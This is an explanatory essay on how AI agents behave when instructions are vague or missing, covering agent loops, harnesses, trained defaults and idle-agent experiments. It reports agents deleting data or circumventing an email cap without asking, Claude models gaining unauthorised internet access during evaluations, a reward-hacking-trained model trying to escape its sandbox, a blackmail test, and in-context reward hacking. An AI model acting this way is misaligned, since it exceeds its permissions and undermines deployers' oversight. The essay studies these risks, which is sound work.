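# Default behaviours of AI agents when instructions are ambiguous or absent

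## How AI agents work and where their instructions run out

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions (search a database, edit a file, send an email) and receive the result of each one. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, which leaves things out. A request may be vague or may not cover a problem that comes up halfway through, or the agent may finish the work and still be running. An agent's default behaviour is, roughly, what it tends to do in these situations. This matters to the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and is responsible for it, because agents now do a good deal of work without anyone checking each step.

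Suppose an office manager writes to an agent at nine in the morning: "Clean up the supplier list and send everyone the new version." The list is a spreadsheet with 340 rows, of which twenty are duplicates and sixty belong to companies that have had no order for three years. The instruction doesn't specify whether to delete the sixty as well as merge the duplicates, or whether "everyone" means the purchasing team or the suppliers. The agent could ask the manager, but suppose it merges the duplicates, deletes the sixty, and addresses an email to the 260 remaining companies. The mail system rejects the message because it allows at most 100 recipients at a time. The agent could report the failure, or it could split the addresses into three batches, which would get the email out but defeat whatever purpose the cap had. The agent finishes by twenty past nine, but the software around it wakes it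 every half hour until six, and nobody has written down what it should do then.

The agent in this story has reached several instruction gaps, points at which its instructions do not settle what it should do next. Nothing in the story is a malfunction. What happens between the manager's message and the agent's first action helps explain why the agent keeps going at each gap.

### The loop

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that agents follow when they write and run code. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding software, called the harness, runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the turn is complete. The cycle is much the same for office work.

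The harness first assembles the context, one long text that holds the standing instructions, a description of each tool, the manager's request and whatever has happened so far. It passes this text to the model, which writes a continuation. The continuation may be a message to the manager or a request to use a tool, such as one that opens the spreadsheet. If it is a tool request, the harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. One message from the manager can lead to dozens of these rounds.

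The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it a stateless text-completion engine, which the harness turns into something with a memory and a goal. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists more fully what the harness controls: what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where the agent stores its state, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. The manager's message left several of these open.

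An agent's behaviour clearly depends on its harness as well as its model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and attributes most of an agent's performance, including how it acts, to the harness. That seems too strong, since the model still writes every proposed action. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test on 50 mobile-software tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. That is one success against six, so the sixfold ratio is unreliable. Still, anyone who tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another has tested a different agent from the one they deploy.

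### What the model sees

The standing instructions are called the system prompt. The deployer or the maker of the harness writes them in advance, and they appear at the start of the context on every call. In a system prompt for the supplier agent, the writer might tell the agent that it works for the purchasing department and should write politely. The writer could also explain what to do when a request is ambiguous, if they anticipated that.

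Permissions control which tool calls go through. Ji and colleagues describe a range of settings, from a human confirming each action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to fully autonomous operation. These settings determine what the agent can do, which may be much more than anyone intended. The supplier agent's account, for example, could delete rows and email outsiders, and the manager had never considered either.

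A model can take in only a limited amount of text in one call, its context window, and long jobs overflow it. Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces older stretches of the context with a summary. The summary can leave out instructions the model was given earlier. If the manager had added "don't contact anyone outside the company", and the summary kept the list of edits but lost that line, every later call would go ahead without it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines the harness as a system that aims to give the model everything useful at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading, but a summary can fall short of that aim.

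Persistent memory lasts from one session to the next and is often just text files, searchable notes or a small database. It can make an agent's guess look like an instruction later. An agent that guesses it should delete the dormant suppliers and then notes "manager wants dormant suppliers removed" will read that line next month as if the manager had written it.

Finally, a harness can call the model on a schedule, with no new message from anyone. Such calls are already in ordinary use. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sorted nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents into clusters and had its model Claude score each for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. "Heartbeat checks", in which an agent checks a system's health, were among the most autonomous, at 8.0, with a risk score of only 1.1. An agent running a heartbeat check still has a task, whereas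 the supplier agent called at half past nine has finished its task and has no new one.

### Why silence does not mean inaction

A language model does not run between calls, and when the harness calls it, it only continues the text it has received. Unlike a person with nothing to do, it cannot stay idle during a call unless someone has arranged for that.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop as a formula that makes the point neatly. Let *g* be the goal, and let *τ*ₜ be the history up to step *t*: the first observation, followed by each round of recorded reasoning, action and result. The agent then draws its next action from a probability distribution:

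*a*ₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | *g*, *τ*ₜ)

Here π is the agent's policy, which maps a goal *g* and a history to a distribution over next actions. It produces a distribution for any *g*, even one that is vague, contradictory or already achieved. When *g* gives little or no guidance, the history and the model's training determine which actions are likely.

An agent therefore stops by producing an output. In Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, every turn ends with a message to the user, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The message may report finished work or ask a follow-up question, and when the harness receives it, it ends the loop and hands control back. A model can also return an empty output, which Ji and colleagues count as a form of non-action alongside clarification (a question to the user), refusal and deferment. So an agent can do nothing, but only if the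 model is likely to produce an output that amounts to "nothing to do" and the harness treats that output as an end.

Some harnesses do the opposite on purpose. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* lists continuation among the standard functions of a harness, and OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* recommends "goals and loops" that keep agents working until a task is finished. This is sensible when a model tends to stop halfway through a long job. When the job is already done, or was never clear, the same routine can call the model again after it stops, and that call can lead to another action, so designers have to include doing nothing as an option.

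### How long agents run, and how widely

If a person reviewed every action before an AI agent took it, gaps in the agent's instructions would cause little more than delay. How far actual oversight falls short of this depends on who is using the agent.

Most runs are short. Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks something, or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns, where the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 before falling somewhat.

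Heavy users look quite different. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex use inside and outside OpenAI. On 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. These totals add up the hours of agents running side by side, so they show how much work one person hands over but indicate little about the length of any single run. OpenAI's staff are also unrepresentative of the average office because they face no usage limits. Running times were far lower outside the company, and about two thirds of users at other organisations never had two agents running at once during the week measured.

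According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

Running is not the same as running unattended, though. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. On shorter work the agents manage more by themselves. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's November figure: agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. (Those hours measure how long the work would take a person. The agent's own running time may be much shorter.)

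OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers outside software development. Johnston and colleagues found that, among people who used either ChatGPT or Codex in a 28-day period, 17.3% of those at outside organisations had used Codex, compared with under 1% of individual account holders. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) put the share at outside organisations at just above zero in August 2025. People who do use Codex are also giving it bigger jobs than before, which have more places where the instructions can run out. The share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight or more hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026, as estimated by an automated classifier on a small sample.

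Supervision of AI agents is loosening, but unevenly. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of these requests, which raises doubts about how closely they read them. Anthropic's newer users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so at least some of them are watching the agent work. Businesses, meanwhile, have become warier. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% allowed some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Some of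 that drop may reflect differences in who answered.

### The argument

These facts about agents suggest a worry, which runs in six steps.

1. Instructions leave gaps.
2. At a gap, agents often act instead of stopping or asking.
3. What they do follows tendencies of the model and the harness that are stable enough to predict.
4. What they do often departs from what the deployer wanted.
5. It looks like ordinary work, so people find the departure late.
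6. Tests with complete instructions therefore overstate how reliable agents are in use, and deployers should find and set the defaults beforehand.

A reliable agent, as the term is used here, consistently completes its tasks and consistently complies with their limits. The supplier agent did well on completion, since it shortened the list and sent the emails. A test that checked only for those results would have passed it.

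Hardly anyone would dispute step 1. Step 2 is more open to dispute, because agents do ask questions. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than its users interrupted it. But when Ji and colleagues gave coding agents deliberately incomplete instructions, the agents acted on a wrong target or went further than the task required in more than half of the runs in which they acted. If agents reliably stopped to ask when instructions were incomplete, tests with complete instructions would still overstate how much work gets done, but the deployer would see the shortfall at once from the unanswered questions.

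Step 4 is easy to overstate, because users often want an agent to act when its instructions leave a gap. Duan and colleagues found that agents recovered without help from 725 of 1,403 errors, and an agent that stopped to report every error would be tiresome to work with. The argument holds only if departures are frequent or harmful enough to matter and stay hidden for a while (step 5), since a manager who spots the deleted rows at 9:05 can restore them before any email goes out.

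Step 3 matters more for the remedy than for the danger. If agents behaved erratically when their instructions had gaps, tests with complete instructions would overstate their performance just as much, but a deployer could not learn their defaults in advance, so the advice to find defaults before deployment would be useless. Whether the tendencies are stable enough to learn in advance depends on where they come from.

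## What a default behaviour is and where it comes from

Suppose the supplier agent receives the office manager's nine o'clock message 100 times, each time with the same spreadsheet. In 70 runs it deletes the sixty dormant companies, in 20 it keeps them, and in 10 it asks the manager whether to delete them. The agent's default behaviour at this gap is the whole 70/20/10 split. In the notation of the agent loop, a default is the distribution π(· | *g*, *τ*) at a point where nothing in the context determines what the agent should do next.

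Defining a default as a distribution means that it includes rare actions. If the agent sent the list to the suppliers themselves in only two runs out of a hundred, those two might well worry the manager more than the other 98. The definition also covers both the model and the harness, since both affect the distribution.

### Chosen, trained and harness defaults

Some defaults are chosen, meaning that somebody wrote them down. A deployer can put "if a request is ambiguous, ask" in the system prompt, and a developer can set the same rule for every customer at once. Such a rule still leaves a gap, because it applies only if the agent treats a word such as "everyone" as ambiguous.

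Trained defaults are by-products of training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the company noticed in February while training its model Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic concluded that the habit had spread from training tasks that did mention one. It rolled back three days of training to remove this and a related problem.

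Harness defaults come from the actions the software offers. If a harness has no tool for asking the user a question and calls the model again whenever it stops, the agent will tend to carry on even if the model is inclined to ask.

In practice, the three kinds of default differ in how easily a deployer can change them. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in a minute and switch harnesses with some work, but usually cannot change the model's training. Any of the three can also be an unanticipated default, meaning one that the deployer neither chose nor knew about. Even a default the developer chose is unanticipated if the deployer never read the documentation.

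### Failures that resemble defaults

An agent can go wrong in several ways that have little to do with gaps in its instructions. The simplest is lacking the ability, as when an agent that can't merge duplicate rows correctly fails however carefully the manager writes the instructions. *PropensityBench*, a test of dangerous behaviour, similarly distinguishes what a model can do from what it would do, and defaults belong in the second category.

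A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. It overlaps with defaults when an agent fills a gap by making something up. If a supplier's email address is missing and the agent invents one, the invented address is a hallucination, and the tendency to fill in missing addresses is a default.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a supplier's email that tells it to forward the price list. These instructions do tell the agent what to do next, but they come from someone it shouldn't obey. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such attacks from harmless tasks that only lack information.

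Reward hacking happens in training. Anthropic defines it as finding ways to fool the training process and earn rewards without completing the task. An agent doing office work may have no score to game, but the evidence on training shows that tendencies from reward hacking can remain afterwards.

Pursuing goals the deployer doesn't share is the behaviour hardest to tell apart from a default. The benchmark *AgentMisalignment* calls this intent misalignment, in which agents "spontaneously pursue goals that diverge from deployer intentions". It measures this with nine evaluations set in realistic deployments and excludes cases where someone prompts the agent to misbehave. A loose reading of the definition would also cover the supplier agent, since the manager never intended to lose sixty companies. But that agent would probably keep all the suppliers if told to, whereas an agent that deleted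 certain suppliers to steer orders to their competitors might just try another way to steer orders.

### The one-sentence test

Because of that difference, we can test any unwanted behaviour by asking whether one added sentence of instruction would have removed it. Let *a* be the unwanted action and *s* the sentence. If the probability of *a* drops from π(*a* | *g*, *τ*) to nearly zero in π(*a* | *g* + *s*, *τ*), the behaviour was a default. The sentence has to express a wish or a fact that the manager had and left out. A sentence explaining how to merge duplicates would not count, because it makes up for the agent's lack of skill.

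Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on a large scale. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and ran each three times with each of 20 combinations of model and harness. The agents complied with the limits on the task in 98.7% of runs when the instructions were complete, and in 4.7% when the limits were missing. They completed about as many tasks either way (77.0% and 77.5%), but every run completed without the stated limits broke at least one of them.

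The 4.7% is not an estimate of how agents behave in ordinary offices, because the researchers gave each task restricted tools that the agent could misuse and held agents to rules that nobody had told them. They also removed hints from tool descriptions as well as from the request, so the two versions of a task sometimes differed by more than a sentence. Still, the comparison shows that most of these violations were defaults in the sense of the test, since the same agents on the same tasks nearly always respected a limit once they were told about it. But more instruction of this kind would not have helped much with the 23% of runs that fell short of completion even with complete instructions.

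The test is harder to apply in some cases, such as when an agent breaks a rule it can still quote. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples that restate the task before choosing an action. They then gave it the task of putting two cellphones in a safe in a simulated household. The model restated the task correctly but put the phone it was holding in a drawer, which was the right move for a different task in the same scene. This was not a default, because the instructions already included the needed sentence, and a deployer who repeats the rule probably won't fix the problem.

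The test for a default behaviour should apply to the context the model had when it acted, whatever the user wrote earlier. For example, a manager may tell an agent not to contact outsiders, but compaction drops that instruction from the summary and the agent then emails the suppliers. The agent disobeyed if judged by the manager's message, but the instruction was missing from the model's context, and restoring it would probably have prevented the email. Judging the action by that context is more useful because it locates the fault in the harness.

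A useful step that nobody asked for can also be a default. If the supplier agent saves a backup of the spreadsheet before editing it, the instruction "don't make copies" would stop it from doing so, which makes the backup a default. Most managers would be glad of the backup, but the test doesn't distinguish good defaults from bad ones.

The wording of a prompt matters too. In three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models had been told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording described the environment incorrectly and did not forbid internet use. It is uncertain whether the new wording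 would have prevented the incidents, since Anthropic also blames the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

### Where trained defaults come from

The most common explanation is that training rewards finished work. Suppose a training task gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, including a question. A guess that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.3 and asking gets 0, so training makes guessing more likely. Ji and colleagues propose this as a cause of the readiness to act that they observed in coding agents, but they did not test it. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) describes the same risk in question answering, where reinforcement fine-tuning (further training by reward) can encourage models to guess at missing information.

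Anthropic found a related but more extreme effect when it trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real training environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulated tests afterwards, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems to succeed at its tasks. Before this training, the same model did nothing as severe. This is good evidence that rewards in training can produce a general willingness to push past limits. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training on sound tasks, where the model is rewarded for actually finishing the task and the resulting persistence may be what customers want.

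Learning from demonstrations may also play a part, and here the measurements are more direct. Liu and colleagues took 400 moments from the middle of tasks in three simulated environments (a household, a set of science experiments and a web shop) and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving everything else unchanged, including the record of earlier actions. The prompt explicitly allowed the model to ask a clarifying question. GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the science environment and 94.6% in the shop. How often it acted depended heavily on whether the scene suggested an obvious next move. In the household, it acted 99.7% of the time when there was one and 28.9% when a choice was still open.

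In many responses, other models noted the problem but went ahead anyway. In the shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged in 920 of its 960 actions that the requirements were missing. Qwen3.5-Plus reasoned that the user must want grey curtains because it had itself just selected grey, and it clicked "buy now". A person who took over a half-finished job might also continue it, but would probably stop before paying.

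To see whether training causes this, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on recorded demonstrations, all with complete task descriptions. They tracked attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the context. Over 800 training updates, attention to the task description fell overall and attention to the current scene rose. Because lower attention alone doesn't prove that a model is ignoring the task, they also swapped in a new task that made the recorded action wrong. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded action more often as training went on.

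The researchers' explanation is that a model can predict a demonstration in two ways. For example, it can predict a recorded purchase by checking the product against the request, or by learning that a purchase follows once all the options have been chosen. Training rewards both equally. When the researchers added a penalty for losing sensitivity to the task, Qwen3-8B repeated fewer wrong actions, which supports this account. However, the fine-tuned models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the evidence from reinforcement learning comes from a single model with 4 billion.

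### Imitation and the harness

Another theory attributes the behaviour to the text that models learn from first. Human writing is full of conscientious employees who work around obstacles without bothering the boss, and a model that has learned to continue such text might act like one. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), from Anthropic, explores a broader version of the idea, in which Claude is something like a character in a story that an AI generates. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as believing that Claude's blackmail in an earlier test originally came from internet text about evil, self-preserving AI. Blackmail is a rather different behaviour from diligence, for which the imitation theory is plausible but remains a conjecture.

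Measurements partly support the harness explanation. Ji and colleagues found that one model asked questions about three times as often in one harness as in another. They suggest that a built-in tool for asking questions accounts for the difference, but this is conjecture because the harnesses also differed in other ways.

A harness can also create tendencies through repetition. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* shows that when an agent's outputs change the world and the results come back as new inputs, the loop can start to optimise for an objective, with harmful side effects, even without a training signal. The thesis's term for this is in-context reward hacking. For instance, an agent that keeps rewriting a supplier email to get more replies might make it steadily more alarming. Each call to the model might look normal on its own, so a deployer who tested one call at a time could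 miss the tendency.

### Whether defaults are predictable

Step 3 of the argument is that agents follow tendencies stable enough to predict when instructions leave a gap. There is some reason to expect this, since training and software both persist from one run to the next. The best-known challenge is *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research fellowship. It examines whether AI systems fail systematically, by pursuing the wrong goal, or incoherently, by doing things that serve no consistent goal.

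The paper splits a model's errors over repeated attempts at the same task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from attempt to attempt. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. At 0 the model errs in the same way every time, and at 1 its errors have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy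 questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest.

Hägele and colleagues conclude in their accompanying post that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. If that also applied to instruction gaps, it would be a problem for step 3, because a deployer could watch an agent handle an ambiguous request sensibly ten times and learn little about how it would handle the request the next time.

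The measure doesn't quite support that reading, however, because high incoherence can simply mean that failures are rare. Suppose a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an agent's code passes a particular check, is scored 1 for failure and 0 for success. If the agent fails with probability *p*, the average squared error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p* − *p*². Incoherence is then (*p* − *p*²)/*p*, or 1 − *p*. An agent that deletes the dormant suppliers every time scores 0, while one that deletes them in one run out of ten scores 0.9, even though it only ever makes that one mistake and a deployer who knew the rate could plan for it.

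Critics made related points when the paper came out. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the blogger RobertM, objected that a ratio doesn't measure the size of the errors, and that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and the team revised its post. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questioned the comparison of long and short attempts. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem justified, so the pattern might come from the questions rather than the models. This objection weakens the paper's explanation more than its forecast, because anyone who deploys a model on long tasks faces the inconsistency whatever its cause.

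A more basic limit is that the paper studied tasks with fixed targets, not instruction gaps, because measuring bias requires a known right answer. Other experiments come closer to what step 3 requires. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-like tasks and scored how similar the runs were, from 0 to 1. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order (0.87) but varied more in the details they passed to those tools (0.69). Both scores were lower on four deliberately ambiguous requests (0.79 and 0.52). The variation in details did little harm in these tasks, where it often meant a differently worded search, but it could do more for the supplier agent, where one such detail is who receives the email.

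Errors can also be consistent. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each by searching a small set of documents. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, though it would have removed many of the errors if they were random. Questions where the model followed nearly the same path every time accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's. The true shares may be lower, because the scoring rejected some correct answers over small differences in wording. These runs averaged only about four to five steps, so they don't contradict the finding that long runs are less consistent.

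*AM-Bench* again comes closest to a direct test, and its results depend on what is missing. Across all the incomplete versions of its tasks, agents in the Codex harness succeeded at least once in three tries 36.1% of the time, but in all three only 9.7% of the time, so whether an agent guesses an unclear request correctly is partly luck. When the limits were missing altogether, a deployer could have predicted the outcome quite safely, because no combination of model and harness succeeded even once and agents broke the limits in about 95% of runs.

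Step 3 therefore holds best for unstated limits and short runs, and is doubtful for long ones. Even where it holds, a deployer can learn only how often a behaviour occurs, and that takes repeated trials. If an agent does something harmful in 2% of runs, 30 trials have only about a 45% chance of showing it at least once. A 95% chance takes about 150 trials.

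## What agents do when they have no task

The supplier agent has finished by 9:20 a.m., but its harness will call it again every half hour from 9:30 a.m. through 6 p.m., making 18 calls with no work to do. Since the model writes something at each call, the agent might report that it has nothing to do, tidy a spreadsheet that is already tidy, or email the suppliers again.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task to see what they would do. Szeider proposes the results as a baseline for predicting how deployed agents behave when they are idle, face an ambiguous task or recover from an error. Eighteen short runs are limited evidence for such a baseline, though other experiments and a few long-running deployments help to check it.

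### Szeider's experiment

Most agents stop when they finish a task. Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, built a loop that kept an agent running. The agent ended each cycle with a private note to itself, and the harness immediately called the model again with that note and the history so far.

The agent had tools to write, read, list, search and delete entries in a memory that lasted from cycle to cycle. Another tool let it send a message to a human operator and wait for the reply. The operator answered messages but did not start conversations. The agent could not run code or change anything outside its own memory.

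Szeider told the agent in its system prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Szeider also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", wrote that it "must proactively choose what to explore", and added "Enjoy!" The experiment covered six models, each run three times for ten cycles, and Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised | Messages to operator per run |
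|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 | |

In the project runs, the agent set itself a project with a concrete result, such as a system for organising notes. In the self-experiments, it tested its own behaviour. One Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its memory instead. It used the last cycle to plan a better experiment. In the philosophical runs, the agent reflected on its own nature. One Opus agent went from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems to theories of consciousness. The models barely agreed about consciousness when Szeider had them rate one another's runs.

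Szeider also reports that none of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools, tried to keep running past the end of its session, or objected to existing in cycles. This is mildly reassuring, though with only a notebook and a message box, the agents had little opportunity to try anything worse. None of them settled for doing nothing.

### The ant-colony run

One of the o3 runs is a good example of self-assigned work. In the first two cycles, the agent set itself the goal of building "a rich knowledge base" and picked ant colonies as its topic. Ants mark good routes with pheromone, a fading scent that other ants follow, and programmers have copied this method to find short paths through networks. The agent wrote an outline and worked through how the marking helps with routing.

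In cycles three to five, the agent looked at how such methods fail, proposed a "negative pheromone" that would mark routes to avoid, and wrote detailed pseudocode for it. In cycles six and seven, it derived equations for a toy network with two links to find out when the algorithm would settle and when it would oscillate. It also connected the idea to reward shaping, which adds rewards or penalties to guide a learning system, and concluded that negative pheromone could act as a soft "shield" against dangerous actions.

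In cycles eight and nine, the agent planned an experiment in a simulated grid and wrote a Python program for it. It could not run the program, so in the last cycle it traced the code by reasoning alone. It predicted that the shielded version would fail much less often, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

Nobody had asked for this work, but each step follows sensibly from the one before, and someone skimming the log would see a research project going well. The only evidence that the method works is the agent's prediction about a program that had at least four bugs and never ran. The idea may still be good, but a deployer reading such a log would have trouble telling that nobody was waiting for the results. This is the worry in step 5 of the argument, that departures look like ordinary work.

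### How far the patterns belong to the models

Szeider calls the models that kept to one pattern deterministic, but three runs are too few to establish that. A model that builds projects with probability *p* does so in all three runs with probability *p*³, which is 12.5% at *p* = 0.5 and falls below 5% only when *p* is under about 0.37. GPT-5 built a project in all three of its runs, but it could still do something else half the time.

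The evidence that the models differ from one another is stronger. Suppose all six drew their runs independently from the same mix of patterns, in the proportions of the table's bottom row. The probability that any one model would show the same pattern three times is then

(7/18)³ + (4/18)³ + (7/18)³ ≈ 0.13

and the chance that three or more of the six would do so is about 3%. This takes the sorting at face value, however, and Szeider drew up the categories from the same runs.

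Szeider also ran the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which should make three runs from the same prompt more alike than they would be at ordinary settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among likely continuations, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. But Grok 4 still produced three different patterns at temperature 0.

The operator's replies steered some of the runs. When the Opus agent linked its own nature to Gödel's theorems, the operator challenged this, and the agent turned to scientific theories instead. Later the operator remarked that their exchange was not an infinite game "since I'm mortal", and the agent made finitude its closing theme. The operator also told the Gemini agent that the purpose was to observe what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. Such replies can hardly explain the o3 runs, which included about two messages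 in total. The replies may explain some of the philosophy, although a model already inclined to philosophise would probably also write to the operator more.

*Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) reports a similar stability in an informal test with more powerful tools. Ou gave Claude and Codex a clean computer each, told them to decide for themselves what to do, and let each run for 42 rounds. Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, and Codex built a to-do app. Ou restarted the test several times and the themes never changed, although Claude sometimes used a different programming language. By the end, both programs were unmaintainable, and Claude's was a single file of tens of thousands of lines.

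Ou's test supports the claim in step 3 that defaults are stable enough to predict, but it also limits what a deployer can predict from Szeider's table. Szeider's Claude agents had only a notebook and never fell into the project-building pattern, whereas Ou's had a computer and always built something. Different Claude versions may explain part of the difference, but the tools probably matter too.

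### Repetition

Ten cycles may be too few to show what happens when an agent runs out of ideas. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent built on a small model, Qwen3-4B, that could set its own tasks and read and write files. Without user requests, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. The paper attributes these choices to the training data, where such exercises are common.

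Some of the repetition came from poor record-keeping. The agent kept only a file of notes from one run to the next, so when it didn't record that it had done a task, it proposed the same one again. Sometimes it repeated a task because it had recorded the result but not the task itself. The work was most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. Users could steer the agent towards newer ideas, but it didn't save their feedback, so the improvement soon wore off.

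These are qualitative observations of a very small model. Larger models may keep better notes, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size. If the supplier agent failed to record that it had sent the list, it might resend the list every half hour.

Agents can also start repeating themselves when they have nothing new to respond to. In *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, Strix describes informal tests of this from December 2025. Strix is an AI agent, built on Claude, that Tim Kellogg uses to manage his tasks. GPT-4o-mini received the prompt "Follow your curiosity" and then ran for 30 rounds without further input. It kept listing topics it could explore but never started on one, and its "collapse fraction", a measure of repetition, was 47%. Adding a persona with values and a purpose lowered this to 34% in one test, but two other personas left it at 47% to 49%.

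Other models varied widely in how much they repeated themselves. On a scale where 1 means that successive outputs use the same words, Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.0, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.89, and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.24. The DeepSeek model got stuck converting hours to minutes and minutes to seconds. Strix attributes the Qwen model's low score to its mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. That conclusion is shaky because the models also differed in their training. The score also wouldn't detect a model that kept making the same point in new words. Still, the tests suggest that collapse is not inevitable, at least over 30 rounds.

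Nautilus' *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself* recounts how Anthropic put two copies of Claude Opus 4 in conversation with open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". According to an interviewee in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* who read the transcripts, basically all of the conversations moved quickly to consciousness and philosophy, then to spirals of gratitude, and then to something like spiritual bliss. The interview mentions the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation that this is a feedback loop in which each copy responds to the other's slight leaning towards being nice and helpful, and the leaning grows.

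Those copies had no job, but something similar happened to agents that did. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small office shop, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive and set sales targets. The two discussed business in a shared Slack channel, where staff sometimes found that they had been chatting all night and had drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one exchange they congratulated each other on 12 hours and 47 minutes of achievement, and they kept replying after sending messages they had described as final.

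Anthropic compares these chats to the self-conversation results. The chats are better evidence about deployment than a laboratory test, because the agents had a standing task and nobody had invited them to explore. The evidence is still limited, since Anthropic doesn't say how often the chats happened, and the channel gave each agent a steady supply of messages to answer. Firmer prompts eventually stopped the chats. By the one-sentence test, that makes the behaviour a default, and it was fairly easy to fix once somebody had noticed it.

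### Free weeks in the AI Village

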